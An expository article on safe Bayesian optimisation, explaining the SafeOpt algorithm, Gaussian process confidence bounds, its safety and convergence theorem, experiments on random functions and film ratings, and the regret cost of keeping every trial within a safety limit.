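# Safe Bayesian optimisation and safe exploration under safety constraints

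## Why trying things out can break a safety limit

Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping every trial, not only the final choice, within set safety limits. The problem arises wherever trials could damage equipment or harm a person, as with a robot arm, a chemical reactor or a patient with an implanted electrode. In this field, a safety constraint requires a measured quantity to stay on the right side of a fixed threshold. For example, the reactor's temperature must stay below a maximum, and the patient's comfort must stay above a minimum.

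This problem affects two families of learning methods, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of a system that is costly to test, such as the gains of a motor controller, and uses a probabilistic model to choose each next trial. It can work with only tens of experiments, so engineers run it directly on machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers on this work. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state, and with neural networks it typically needs millions of interactions. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) brought the strict form of the safety requirement into Bayesian optimisation and introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that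 tests only settings it can already certify as safe. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, one of the paper's four authors, and his collaborators have since extended the idea to flying robots, particle accelerators and reinforcement learning.

### Exploration and exploitation

A learner that picks its own trials can exploit, by choosing what has worked best so far, or explore, by choosing something whose result it does not know. Suppose a pump runs acceptably at setting 3 and nobody has ever run it at 5. As long as the learner stays at 3, it collects almost no data about 5, and if 5 is twice as good it will never find out. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) makes this explicit in its model of a cautious learner. The learner sees only the reward of the action it takes, so when it holds back, it learns nothing about what acting would have brought.

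Stenger and colleagues' tutorial example shows how quickly exploration leads to extreme settings. Bayesian optimisation tunes one parameter, between −10 and −2, of a controller that has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. After three random trials, the model predicts a lower cost near the bottom of the range, and its predictions there are very uncertain because no trial has fallen in that region. Both are reasons to explore there, so the next trial is at −10, the edge of the range the engineers allowed. This is good practice in a computer simulation, but on a real machine it means testing the setting the experimenters know least about.

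Standard theory accepts such trials because it assumes that later gains can make up for any mistake. Liaw and Plaut point out that nearly all theory of sequential decisions relies on this, usually by assuming that rewards are bounded or that the environment resets after each attempt. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

### Three meanings of a safe learner

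An engineer who asks for a safe learner may mean only that the final choice must be safe. Constrained Bayesian optimisation is designed for that requirement. It fits one model to performance and another to the constraint, and a common version scores each candidate by multiplying its expected improvement by the probability that it satisfies the constraint. A candidate with an expected improvement of 10 and a 50% chance of breaking the limit scores 5, so the algorithm will test it before a candidate that is certain to be safe but has an expected improvement of 4. Stenger and colleagues stress that constrained Bayesian optimisation explicitly permits violations during the search.

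Whether a violation is acceptable depends on its consequences. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes feasibility constraints, such as a design requirement that a useless prototype fails to meet, from safety constraints, where the test itself breaks the equipment or kills someone. It also describes an intermediate approach in which the experimenter sets a budget of permitted failures and the algorithm has failed once it exceeds that budget. In the strictest case, the budget is zero. A larger budget may be justified when a failure only crashes a simulation or makes a robot fall onto a mat.

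A second possible demand concerns the average over training. Constrained Markov decision processes, the usual framework in reinforcement learning, take this form, with a cap on expected total cost. In Bayesian optimisation, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, cap the fraction of trials that break the limit. If $q(x_t)$ is the safety value of the setting tried at step $t$, and negative values are unsafe, they require

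$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(q(x_t)<0\big)\le\alpha .$$

If the permitted violation rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, up to five of 50 trials may be unsafe. The algorithm uses online conformal prediction, which corrects its uncertainty intervals as it runs, based on feedback on its past decisions. The bound on the violation rate is certain when the safety reading is free of noise, and holds with a probability set by the user when the reading is noisy. This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the constraint function. However, $\alpha$ cannot be zero, and any one of the five permitted violations could destroy the machine.

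The strictest requirement, which defines safe exploration, is that every trial be safe. Sui and colleagues write this as $f(x_t)\ge h$ for every round $t$, where $f$ is the unknown function and $h$ the threshold. For systems that move through states, the requirement also covers what can happen after each action. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) requires every intermediate policy to be safe and does not let the learner halt just before an unsafe state, since a car at speed, for example, cannot end the trial at that point. An action therefore counts as safe only if some way of continuing keeps all later states within the limit.

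An algorithm built for the strict demand can still break the safety limit more often than one that is not. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) compared SafeOpt, which is built for that demand, with constrained Bayesian optimisation over runs of 50 trials before moving to a real linear axis drive. When its model parameters came from tuning, SafeOpt broke the constraint more often, because it deliberately samples near the boundary of the safe region to enlarge that region. Holding the parameters fixed reduced the violations but slowed the search, and the engineers used constrained Bayesian optimisation, with extra safety measures, on the real drive. The best setting in that problem was far from the limit, which favours a method that does not deliberately sample near the boundary.

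In all three demands, the threshold may apply to the expected value at a setting or to each noisy outcome, and papers often pass over this ambiguity. In Sui and colleagues' formulation, the function $f$ is an expected reward, so a setting is safe if its average result clears the threshold. Stenger and colleagues instead define safe Bayesian optimisation by the noisy result of each trial, and for constrained Bayesian optimisation they use a limit that must hold with a set probability. If outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a setting whose average lies 0.1 above the threshold yields an outcome below it about 16% of the time, and a setting whose average is exactly at the threshold does so half the time. Limiting the average is appropriate when this scatter comes from a poor sensor, because the error is only in the measurement. But it permits harm when the outcomes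 themselves vary, as when the same stimulation hurts a patient on one day and not on the next.

### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

To keep a trial within a safety limit, a learner must predict the outcome at settings it has not tried and reliably estimate how wrong that prediction could be. Most methods get both from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It is built from a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives how strongly the function's values at two settings are expected to agree. With the usual kernels, this agreement is strong for nearby settings and weakens with distance.

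Suppose the learner has tried settings $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and recorded the results in a list $y_t$, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Write $K_t$ for the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, $k_t(x)$ for the list of kernel values between a new setting $x$ and each tried one, and $I$ for the identity matrix. If the prediction before any data is zero everywhere, the updated prediction, or posterior mean, is

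$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^{\top}\left(K_t+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}y_t ,$$

and the posterior variance, the square of the remaining uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$, is

$$\sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^{\top}\left(K_t+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of past results in which related settings count for more. The variance starts at its prior value $k(x,x)$ and falls as trials accumulate nearby. For a given kernel, the variance depends only on which settings the learner has tried, not on the results $y_t$.

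The lower confidence bound computed from these two numbers is $\mu_t(x)-\beta\sigma_t(x)$ and the upper bound is $\mu_t(x)+\beta\sigma_t(x)$, where the factor $\beta$ sets how wide the interval is. Many practitioners set $\beta$ to 2 or 3, which voids the formal guarantees.

One observation is enough to see the conflict between learning and safety. Let the learner have tried setting 0 and measured 1. The kernel is $\exp(-d^2/2)$ for two settings at distance $d$, the noise variance is 0.01, the safety threshold is 0 and $\beta$ is 2. The matrix shrinks to the single number 1.01, so that, with $k$ short for $\exp(-d^2/2)$,

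$$\mu=\frac{k}{1.01},\qquad \sigma^2=1-\frac{k^2}{1.01}.$$

| Distance from the tried setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Model's probability of a value below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.19 | practically 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 2.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 | 2.20 | 23% |
| 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.90 | −1.35 | 2.23 | 31% |
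| 3.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 | 2.01 | 50% |

The lower bound reaches zero where $k^2$ is about 0.81, at a distance of about 0.46. A learner restricted to settings with a non-negative lower bound must stay within that distance of the known setting. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser has no such restriction. GP-UCB, a classic selection rule, picks the setting with the highest upper bound, which here is at a distance of about 1.27. The mean there is 0.44 and the standard deviation 0.90, so under the model there is a 31% chance that the true value lies below the threshold. The rule favours uncertain settings by design, and Sui and colleagues report that it does not stay safe in theory or in their experiments.

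The example also shows that safety depends heavily on choices made before the first trial. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 cuts the permitted distance from 0.46 to 0.31. The kernel matters at least as much. If the true function varies over half the distance that the kernel assumes, the probability of a violation at 0.46 is about 20% instead of 2.3%, and nothing in the learner's own calculations reveals this.

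Even a correct 2.3% applies to only one setting at one moment, and a learner makes many trials. If each step of a run carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. To hold the risk for the whole run to 5%, the risk at each step would have to be about 0.005%. Errors in a Gaussian process at neighbouring settings are not independent, so the real total can be smaller, but this can't be assumed in advance. The proofs therefore use a stronger kind of bound. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) states the requirement that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function lies between the lower and upper bounds at all settings and all times at once. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the chance that the bounds fail anywhere during a run is at most 5%. A promise that "every trial is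 safe" nearly always means that the entire run is safe with high probability.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

The example assumed both the kernel and that the first trial, at setting 0, was harmless. A learner needs both kinds of assumption. If the unknown function can take any value anywhere, results from a thousand settings give no information about the next one. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, and add that the learner would not know where to begin. They therefore assume a safe seed, which is one or more settings known to be safe before learning starts. They also assume that the function has some regularity, so that results at the seed give information about nearby settings.

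One simple form of regularity is an upper limit on how fast a function can change per unit of distance, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose an oven reads 60 degrees at the current setting, the safety limit is 80, and engineers know that the temperature changes by at most 10 degrees per unit of the dial. The Lipschitz constant is then 10, and every setting within two units is safe, with no probability involved. Without such a limit, the engineers could infer nothing about the next notch on the dial from the reading of 60.

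The same holds for systems that evolve over time. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) studies one of the simplest control problems, a linear system whose behaviour depends on two unknown numbers. If those numbers could take any values, no first action would be safe for all of them, so the proofs assume a bounded range narrow enough to keep the first actions safe. Yang and colleagues prove the regularity half of the requirement. Their learner may collect data only inside the region it considers safe. To enlarge that region, it must rule out some of the bad outcomes that its model still allows outside. Data from inside can do this only if the system's behaviour is continuous in some sense, so that what happens on one side of the boundary limits what can happen on the other.

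Liaw and Plaut show that a seed and regularity together may not be enough. They start with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss, and the learner can only guess. Their own model is milder. In each round the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward of at most 1 that may be arbitrarily negative. The learner knows that acting gives a positive reward at one reference input, and that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from it. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and every input lies at distance $T$ from the reference. Acting might give 1 everywhere, or it might give $1-LT$ at that distance, and both cases are consistent with what the learner knows. With $L=1$ and $T=100$, acting even once in the second case loses 99, while never acting in the first forgoes 100. No strategy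 does well in both cases, because the inputs are too far from the reference for the safe starting point and the smoothness of the function to help.

The missing knowledge can also come from other sources, and Liaw and Plaut sort earlier work by which source it uses. Some methods assume that the learner knows the safety constraint exactly from the start, which removes the difficulty because the learner no longer has to discover the constraint. Others give the learner a fallback action that meets the constraint with a known margin. If the damage from any single step is also bounded, the learner can calculate how much exploration the margin allows. Robotics uses a related idea, the backup policy, which is known to be safe and takes over when an exploratory run comes too close to danger. A third group lets the learner ask a mentor, which works as long as every deployed system has a competent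 mentor available.

Starting from a safe seed is still the usual choice. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes that the system starts inside a known safe set, and compares this to the safe seed used in work from Sui and colleagues through 2025. Even Zhang and colleagues, whose guarantee requires no assumptions about the constraint function, start from at least one setting known to be safe. The assumption is often mild in practice, since a machine that needs tuning is usually already running on a setting that does no damage. It is much harder to defend for a new machine or drug.

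### When a simulator is enough

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offline training can remove the problem. If a high-fidelity simulator or a very large set of recorded data exists, the learner can train offline, where failures do no harm, and go into service only when training is finished. Safe exploration is then unnecessary, though the final choice must still be safe.

Training in a simulator first does not ensure safety when the simulator is wrong about which actions are safe. Yang and colleagues argue that near-perfect simulators are rarely available for robots and road traffic, because the physics is complex and data for a specific task are scarce. A policy that trains in simulation and then keeps learning on the real system faces the same uncertainty as any other learner once it leaves the region shown to be safe. Simulators also tend to be least reliable near the limits, where tyres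 slip and materials give way, because engineers have few measurements there to check them against.

An imperfect simulator can still supply the kind of prior knowledge that safe exploration needs. Stenger and colleagues describe how its output can replace the flat zero prediction from which a Gaussian process normally starts, so that the model begins with a rough estimate across the whole range of settings. They also describe how any model of the system can suggest the first setting to try. A setting that causes no harm in simulation is a candidate for the safe seed, but someone still has to establish that it causes none on the machine.

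## SafeOpt: testing only what is already known to be safe

SafeOpt uses a safe seed and a limit on how fast a function can change to choose trials. The user supplies a finite list $D$ of settings, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant $L$, a seed set $S_0$ and a safety threshold $h$. In the original version, one function $f$ measures both performance and safety, as when a patient's response to stimulation should be as strong as possible and must never fall below a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) later used separate functions for performance and safety, because a robot's controller can follow its path closely on average and still exceed an input limit.

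### One round of the algorithm

Each round begins with the interval between the lower and upper confidence bounds after the previous $t-1$ trials, $Q_t(x)=[\mu_{t-1}(x)\pm\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)]$.

SafeOpt keeps only the part of this interval that also lies in the intervals from all earlier rounds, $C_t(x)=C_{t-1}(x)\cap Q_t(x)$. For a seed setting, the interval starts as all values from $h$ upwards, since the user vouches for its safety. For any other setting, it starts as the whole number line. The lower end of $C_t(x)$ is $\ell_t(x)$, the upper end is $u_t(x)$ and the width is $w_t(x)=u_t(x)-\ell_t(x)$. Because of the intersection, the lower end never falls and the upper end never rises, so a setting that SafeOpt has certified as safe stays certified.

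The safe set comes next. With $d(x,x')$ as the distance between two settings, it is

$$S_t=\bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\big\{x'\in D:\ \ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\big\}.$$

SafeOpt adds a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting already in the set has a worst-case value high enough that even the steepest fall $L$ permits between the two would leave $x'$ at or above the threshold.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt looks for settings that are worth a trial. The potential maximisers are those that could still turn out to be the best:

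$$M_t=\big\{x\in S_t:\ u_t(x)\ge\max_{x'\in S_t}\ell_t(x')\big\}.$$

A setting leaves this group once its best case is worse than some other setting's worst case. The potential expanders are the settings where a good result could enlarge the safe set. For each safe setting $x$, SafeOpt counts the uncertified settings that would become safe if the value at $x$ equalled its upper bound, and keeps $x$ if there is at least one:

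$$g_t(x)=\big|\{x'\in D\setminus S_t:\ u_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\}\big|,\qquad G_t=\{x\in S_t:\ g_t(x)>0\}.$$

The next trial goes to the most uncertain member of the two groups together,

$$x_t=\arg\max_{x\in M_t\cup G_t}w_t(x).$$

SafeOpt runs the trial, updates the Gaussian process with the result and starts the next round. Whenever the user stops, it recommends the setting in the safe set with the highest lower bound, $\hat x_t=\arg\max_{x\in S_t}\ell_t(x)$. A natural time to stop is when the interval of every setting in $M_t\cup G_t$ is at most as wide as the user's target accuracy $\varepsilon$.

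SafeOpt therefore uses pessimistic lower bounds to judge safety and optimistic upper bounds to judge which safe trials might be useful. Berkenkamp and colleagues reject the simpler rule of testing the most uncertain setting anywhere in the safe set, because it uses trials to learn the function in places that can neither hold the optimum nor extend the safe set. In their description, a run usually begins almost entirely with exploration, since the most uncertain settings tend to lie on the edge of the safe set. Once results near the edge come close to the limit, SafeOpt alternates between expanding the safe set and searching for the best setting. The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still computes the same three sets but changes how the confidence intervals account for noise.

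### A worked example

Let the settings be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 6, with a threshold of 0, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and setting 0 as the seed. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that one trial narrows the interval at the tried setting to 0.1 on either side of the true value, and that intervals at untried settings widen with distance from the nearest trial and have lower ends too low to certify any new setting as safe. The true function, which is not given to the algorithm, starts at 0.7, rises to a peak of 1.3 at setting 1.0 and falls to 0 at setting 2.4.

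| Trial | Setting | True value | Interval after the trial | Safe set after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 to 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0 to 2.3 |

After the first trial, the value at setting 0 is at least 0.6. The function can fall by at most 1 per unit, so it cannot reach the threshold of 0 before setting 0.6, and SafeOpt certifies the settings up to that point. Setting 0.6 is now the most uncertain safe setting, and a good result there would certify more, so SafeOpt tries it next. The lower bound there rises to 0.9, which extends the safe set to 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. A trial at 1.5 extends it to 2.2. The fourth trial, at 2.2, gives a value close to the threshold and adds only setting 2.3. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, each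 trial certifies settings up to a distance equal to its lower bound, so the steps are shorter where the function is closer to the threshold.

The largest gap between tried settings now runs from 0.6 to 1.5, and setting 1.0 lies near its middle. Its upper bound exceeds 0.9, the best lower bound so far, so it is a potential maximiser and SafeOpt tries it fifth. Its lower bound is then 1.2, which exceeds the upper bounds at the four earlier settings (0.8, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3). None of those settings can be the best, so SafeOpt would recommend setting 1.0. Further trials at the edge achieve almost nothing, because setting 2.3 has a true value of 0.1 and SafeOpt could certify 2.4 from there only if the lower bound equalled that value, with no uncertainty left.

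### The reachable optimum

Suppose the same function stays below 0 between settings 2.4 and 3.4 and then climbs to a second peak of 2.0 at setting 5.4. This peak is safe and much better than the first, but SafeOpt never tests it. The function equals 0 at setting 2.4 and changes by at most 1 per unit, so its value at any setting $x$ to the left of 2.4 is at most $2.4-x$. A value of $2.4-x$ certifies settings only up to $x+(2.4-x)=2.4$. More trials or better sensors would not help, because even perfect knowledge of the function to the left of the dip would certify nothing beyond 2.4.

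Sui and colleagues therefore do not measure SafeOpt against the best setting overall. They ask which settings any algorithm could certify if it could learn $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ at every setting it may try. One step of such certification enlarges a set $S$ to

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\big\{x\in D:\ \exists\,x'\in S,\ f(x')-\varepsilon-L\,d(x',x)\ge h\big\}.$$

Repeating the step from the seed until nothing more enters gives the reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$, and the reachable optimum is the highest value in it:

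$$f^*_\varepsilon=\max_{x\in\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)}f(x).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the reachable set in the example runs from 0 to 2.3, and the reachable optimum is 1.3, compared with 2.0 for the best safe setting overall. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) stress in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that the benchmark depends on the seed. If the engineers also knew that setting 4.0 was safe, the higher peak would become reachable. Some later methods cross such gaps by making further assumptions.

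The reachable set also depends on $L$. A value that is too low invalidates the safety argument, and one that is too high shortens every step. With $L=2$, the first trial in the example would certify settings only up to 0.3. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most existing methods for introducing an extra critical parameter such as $L$, and for needing a finite list of settings. Sui and colleagues offer a partial remedy by also certifying a setting when its own lower bound $\ell_t(x')$ reaches $h$. In practice a user can rely on this test alone and drop the Lipschitz constant. The altered algorithm expands more aggressively, but its guarantee on the number of trials is weaker.

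### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for SafeOpt has four assumptions. First, the seed contains at least one setting, and all its settings are safe. Second, the function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Third, the noise has mean zero regardless of what happened before, and its magnitude never exceeds a fixed bound. Fourth, the function's RKHS norm is at most a known number $B$.

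The RKHS norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. One can build functions by adding scaled copies of the kernel, each a bump centred on some setting. If the kernel has height 1, a single bump scaled to height 3 has a norm of 3. A function that changes direction over a short distance needs large bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel, so its norm is large compared with its height. The bound $B$ thus rules out functions with sharp features that a few trials would miss. The bound involves no probability, and Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm is at most $B$.

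The theorem also prescribes how wide to make the confidence bounds:

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\gamma_t$ is the maximum information gain, a measure of how much $t$ trials can teach about the function. Given these assumptions and this $\beta_t$, both of the following hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

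$$f(x_t)\ge h\ \text{ for every } t\ge1,\qquad f(\hat x_t)\ge f^*_\varepsilon-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } t\ge t^*.$$

Every trial is safe, and after at most $t^*$ trials the recommended setting is within $\varepsilon$ of the reachable optimum. The number $t^*$ is the smallest positive integer that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})},$$

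where $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings that SafeOpt could reach with perfect measurements, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. More reachable settings, a more complex function or a stricter accuracy all raise the bound. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes the right-hand side four times as large.

These formulas are far too conservative to use directly. With $B=1$, $\gamma_t=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 668 at the tenth trial, whereas practitioners use 2 or 3. Fiedler and colleagues point out that bounds this wide can stop SafeOpt from ever leaving its seed. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a newer result, $\beta_t=B+4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$ for a single function, which gives about 2.5 for the same inputs and a noise level of 0.1.

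The bound on the number of trials remains loose even then. In the worked example, SafeOpt could reach 25 settings with perfect measurements. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a noise level of 0.1, with $\beta$ held at 2.5 and $\gamma$ at 10, the inequality requires more than 280,000 trials, although five trials were enough to find the peak. Amani and colleagues note that loose constants affect the guarantees of all algorithms of this type and make the algorithms hard to compare by theory alone. The bound does establish that the search finishes in finite time and how the effort grows with the difficulty of the problem.

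### Information gain

The maximum information gain comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, the paper that introduced GP-UCB and whose authors include Krause. For a set $A$ of trials with kernel table $K_A$, the information gained about the function is

$$I(y_A;f)=\tfrac12\ln\det\big(I+\sigma^{-2}K_A\big),$$

and $\gamma_t$ is the largest value that any choice of $t$ trials can achieve. It describes a best case, in which the experimenter places every trial where it teaches the most.

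Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the prior variance is 1. One trial gives an information gain of $\tfrac12\ln 101$, or about 2.31. A second trial at the same setting raises the total only to $\tfrac12\ln 201$, about 2.65, because it mostly repeats the first. A second trial far enough away that the two values are unrelated doubles the total to 4.62. Under a smooth kernel, each result provides much information about other settings, so later trials soon add little and $\gamma_t$ grows slowly. It grows faster under a rough kernel.

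Srinivas and colleagues bound the growth of $\gamma_T$ for common kernels. In $d$ dimensions, it grows at most in proportion to $d\ln T$ for linear functions and to $(\ln T)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel, the smooth kernel used in the previous section's example. For the rougher Matérn family, with smoothness parameter $\nu$, their bound is $T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

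These rates matter for SafeOpt because $\gamma$ enters the condition for $t^*$ both directly and through $\beta^2$. The left-hand side therefore grows with the number of trials only if $\gamma_t$ grows more slowly than the square root of $t$. With two dimensions and $\nu=2.5$, the exponent from 2009 is 0.55, which is too large. Vakili and Khezeli (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, proved a much tighter bound for this family, with exponent $d/(2\nu+d)$. In this case it is 0.29, which is small enough. For a finite list of settings, $\gamma_t$ eventually grows only logarithmically under any kernel, so $t^*$ always exists, but $t^*$ can depend heavily on the length of the list unless the kernel keeps $\gamma_t$ small.

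### Why the proof works

The safety half takes one line once the confidence bounds hold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the function lies inside $C_t(x)$ for all settings and all rounds at once. If SafeOpt certifies $x'$ from a setting $x$, then

$$f(x')\ \ge\ f(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ \ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h.$$

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, the second uses the confidence bound, and the third uses the rule for admitting settings to the safe set. SafeOpt tries only settings in that set, so every trial is safe.

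The convergence half divides a run into stages, during each of which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, $M_t$ and $G_t$ can only shrink, so the width at the chosen setting keeps falling. Information gain limits how long this can take. Srinivas and colleagues show that the information from a sequence of trials is a sum with one term per trial, and that each term grows with the model's uncertainty at the chosen setting just before the trial. The sum cannot exceed $\gamma$, so the algorithm cannot keep finding settings about which it is very uncertain. In terms of widths,

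$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t(x_t)^2\ \le\ C_1\,\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T .$$

The widths fall during a stage, so the last width is no larger than the average, and it drops below $\varepsilon$ after about $C_1\beta^2\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ trials.

At that point, either the safe set grows or no further setting can be certified at accuracy $\varepsilon$. Suppose an uncertified setting $x'$ is one step away, meaning that some safe $x$ satisfies $f(x)-\varepsilon-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$. The upper bound at $x$ is at least $f(x)$, so $x$ is a potential expander and its interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$. Its lower bound therefore exceeds $f(x)-\varepsilon$, which certifies $x'$. Similarly, the best safe setting is always a potential maximiser, so its lower bound is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The setting that SafeOpt recommends has a lower bound at least as high.

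Each new stage adds at least one setting to the safe set, which can never grow beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$, so there are at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$ stages. Multiplying this number by the length of a stage gives the theorem's bound on $t^*$. The bound is so pessimistic because it allows for a run in which each long stage certifies only one new setting, whereas the first trial in the worked example certified six.

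### Tests on random functions and film ratings

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and with a simple compromise they call Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB certifies settings as safe the same way SafeOpt does, but always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound and never chooses one just to expand the safe set.

For the synthetic test, they drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, on a 50 by 50 grid of settings. For each function, they chose 100 random safe seeds and ran 100 trials from each seed. They estimated the Lipschitz constant from the slopes of several functions drawn from the same process. They measured success by the gap between the reachable optimum and the best value found so far.

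SafeOpt had a smaller gap than Safe-UCB on average. In some runs, Safe-UCB stopped at a local optimum because the settings at the edge of its safe set had values only slightly above the threshold. It never tested them because their values were too low, so it never reached the settings beyond them. SafeOpt tests such settings whatever their value because they are potential expanders. It can therefore cross a dip that stays above the threshold, but not one that falls below it, like the dip in the worked example. GP-UCB ended with a negative gap because it could pass through unsafe settings and find values above the reachable optimum. Some of its trials fell below the threshold, which was very unlikely with SafeOpt or Safe-UCB.

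The second test used the MovieLens-100k dataset, which contains ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. A recommendation counted as safe if the user had rated the film at or above the mean of all ratings. The researchers used ratings from a set of training users to describe each film and each user by 20 numbers. They modelled a new user's ratings as a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Each algorithm made at most 300 recommendations, only from films the user had rated, and received the recorded rating after each one.

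GP-UCB violated the safety threshold much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. When the researchers let the runs continue after a violation, GP-UCB covered almost the whole reachable set, but its recommendations had a lower average rating and varied more. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which that user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. A third test, on recorded muscle responses to spinal stimulation in rats, gave similar results.

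The synthetic test draws its functions from the same model that SafeOpt uses, which makes it the fairest check of the algorithm but also favours SafeOpt. The film test is closer to real use because the model only approximates people's taste, and violations there became rare but did not disappear. It is still a mild test, because users had probably chosen most of the films they rated, leaving fewer disliked films in the pool than in a full catalogue. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the paper's description that the experiments used a heuristic $\beta$, in which case neither test checks the theorem itself.

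### What safety costs in regret

SafeOpt's guarantee concerns the setting it recommends at the end. It leaves open how good the trials are along the way, beyond being safe. On a test bench this hardly matters, but in a clinical trial every participant receives one of the settings. The usual measure is regret, the shortfall from the best choice summed over all trials:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x^*)-f(x_t)\big).$$

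An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per trial tends to zero. Srinivas and colleagues proved that GP-UCB achieves $R_T\le\sqrt{C_1T\beta_T^2\gamma_T}$.

In the worked example, the five trials fall short of the reachable optimum of 1.3 by 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 1.1 and 0, for a total of 2.5. The trial at setting 2.2, next to the threshold, accounts for almost half of this. It only enlarged the safe set, and there were no good settings beyond 2.2. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, identify such expansion as the main obstacle to low regret under a safety constraint, because it is pure exploration and may require many trials at very poor settings.

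Amani and colleagues pay this cost in a separate opening phase. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, models performance $f$ and safety $g$ with two Gaussian processes. It first makes $T'$ random trials within the seed, and from these it estimates where $g$ is safe. It then follows GP-UCB, restricted to settings whose lower bound for $g$ reaches the threshold. With high probability, the regret satisfies

$$R_T\ \le\ \Delta\,T'+\sqrt{C_1T\beta_T^2\gamma_T},$$

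where $\Delta$ is an upper limit on the difference in performance between any two settings. The second term is the ordinary regret of GP-UCB, so $\Delta T'$ is the price of safety. The length $T'$ grows in proportion to $\beta_T^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the margin by which the best setting must clear the threshold. In their analysis $\beta_T^2$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, so for simple constraints the opening phase becomes a negligible part of a long run.

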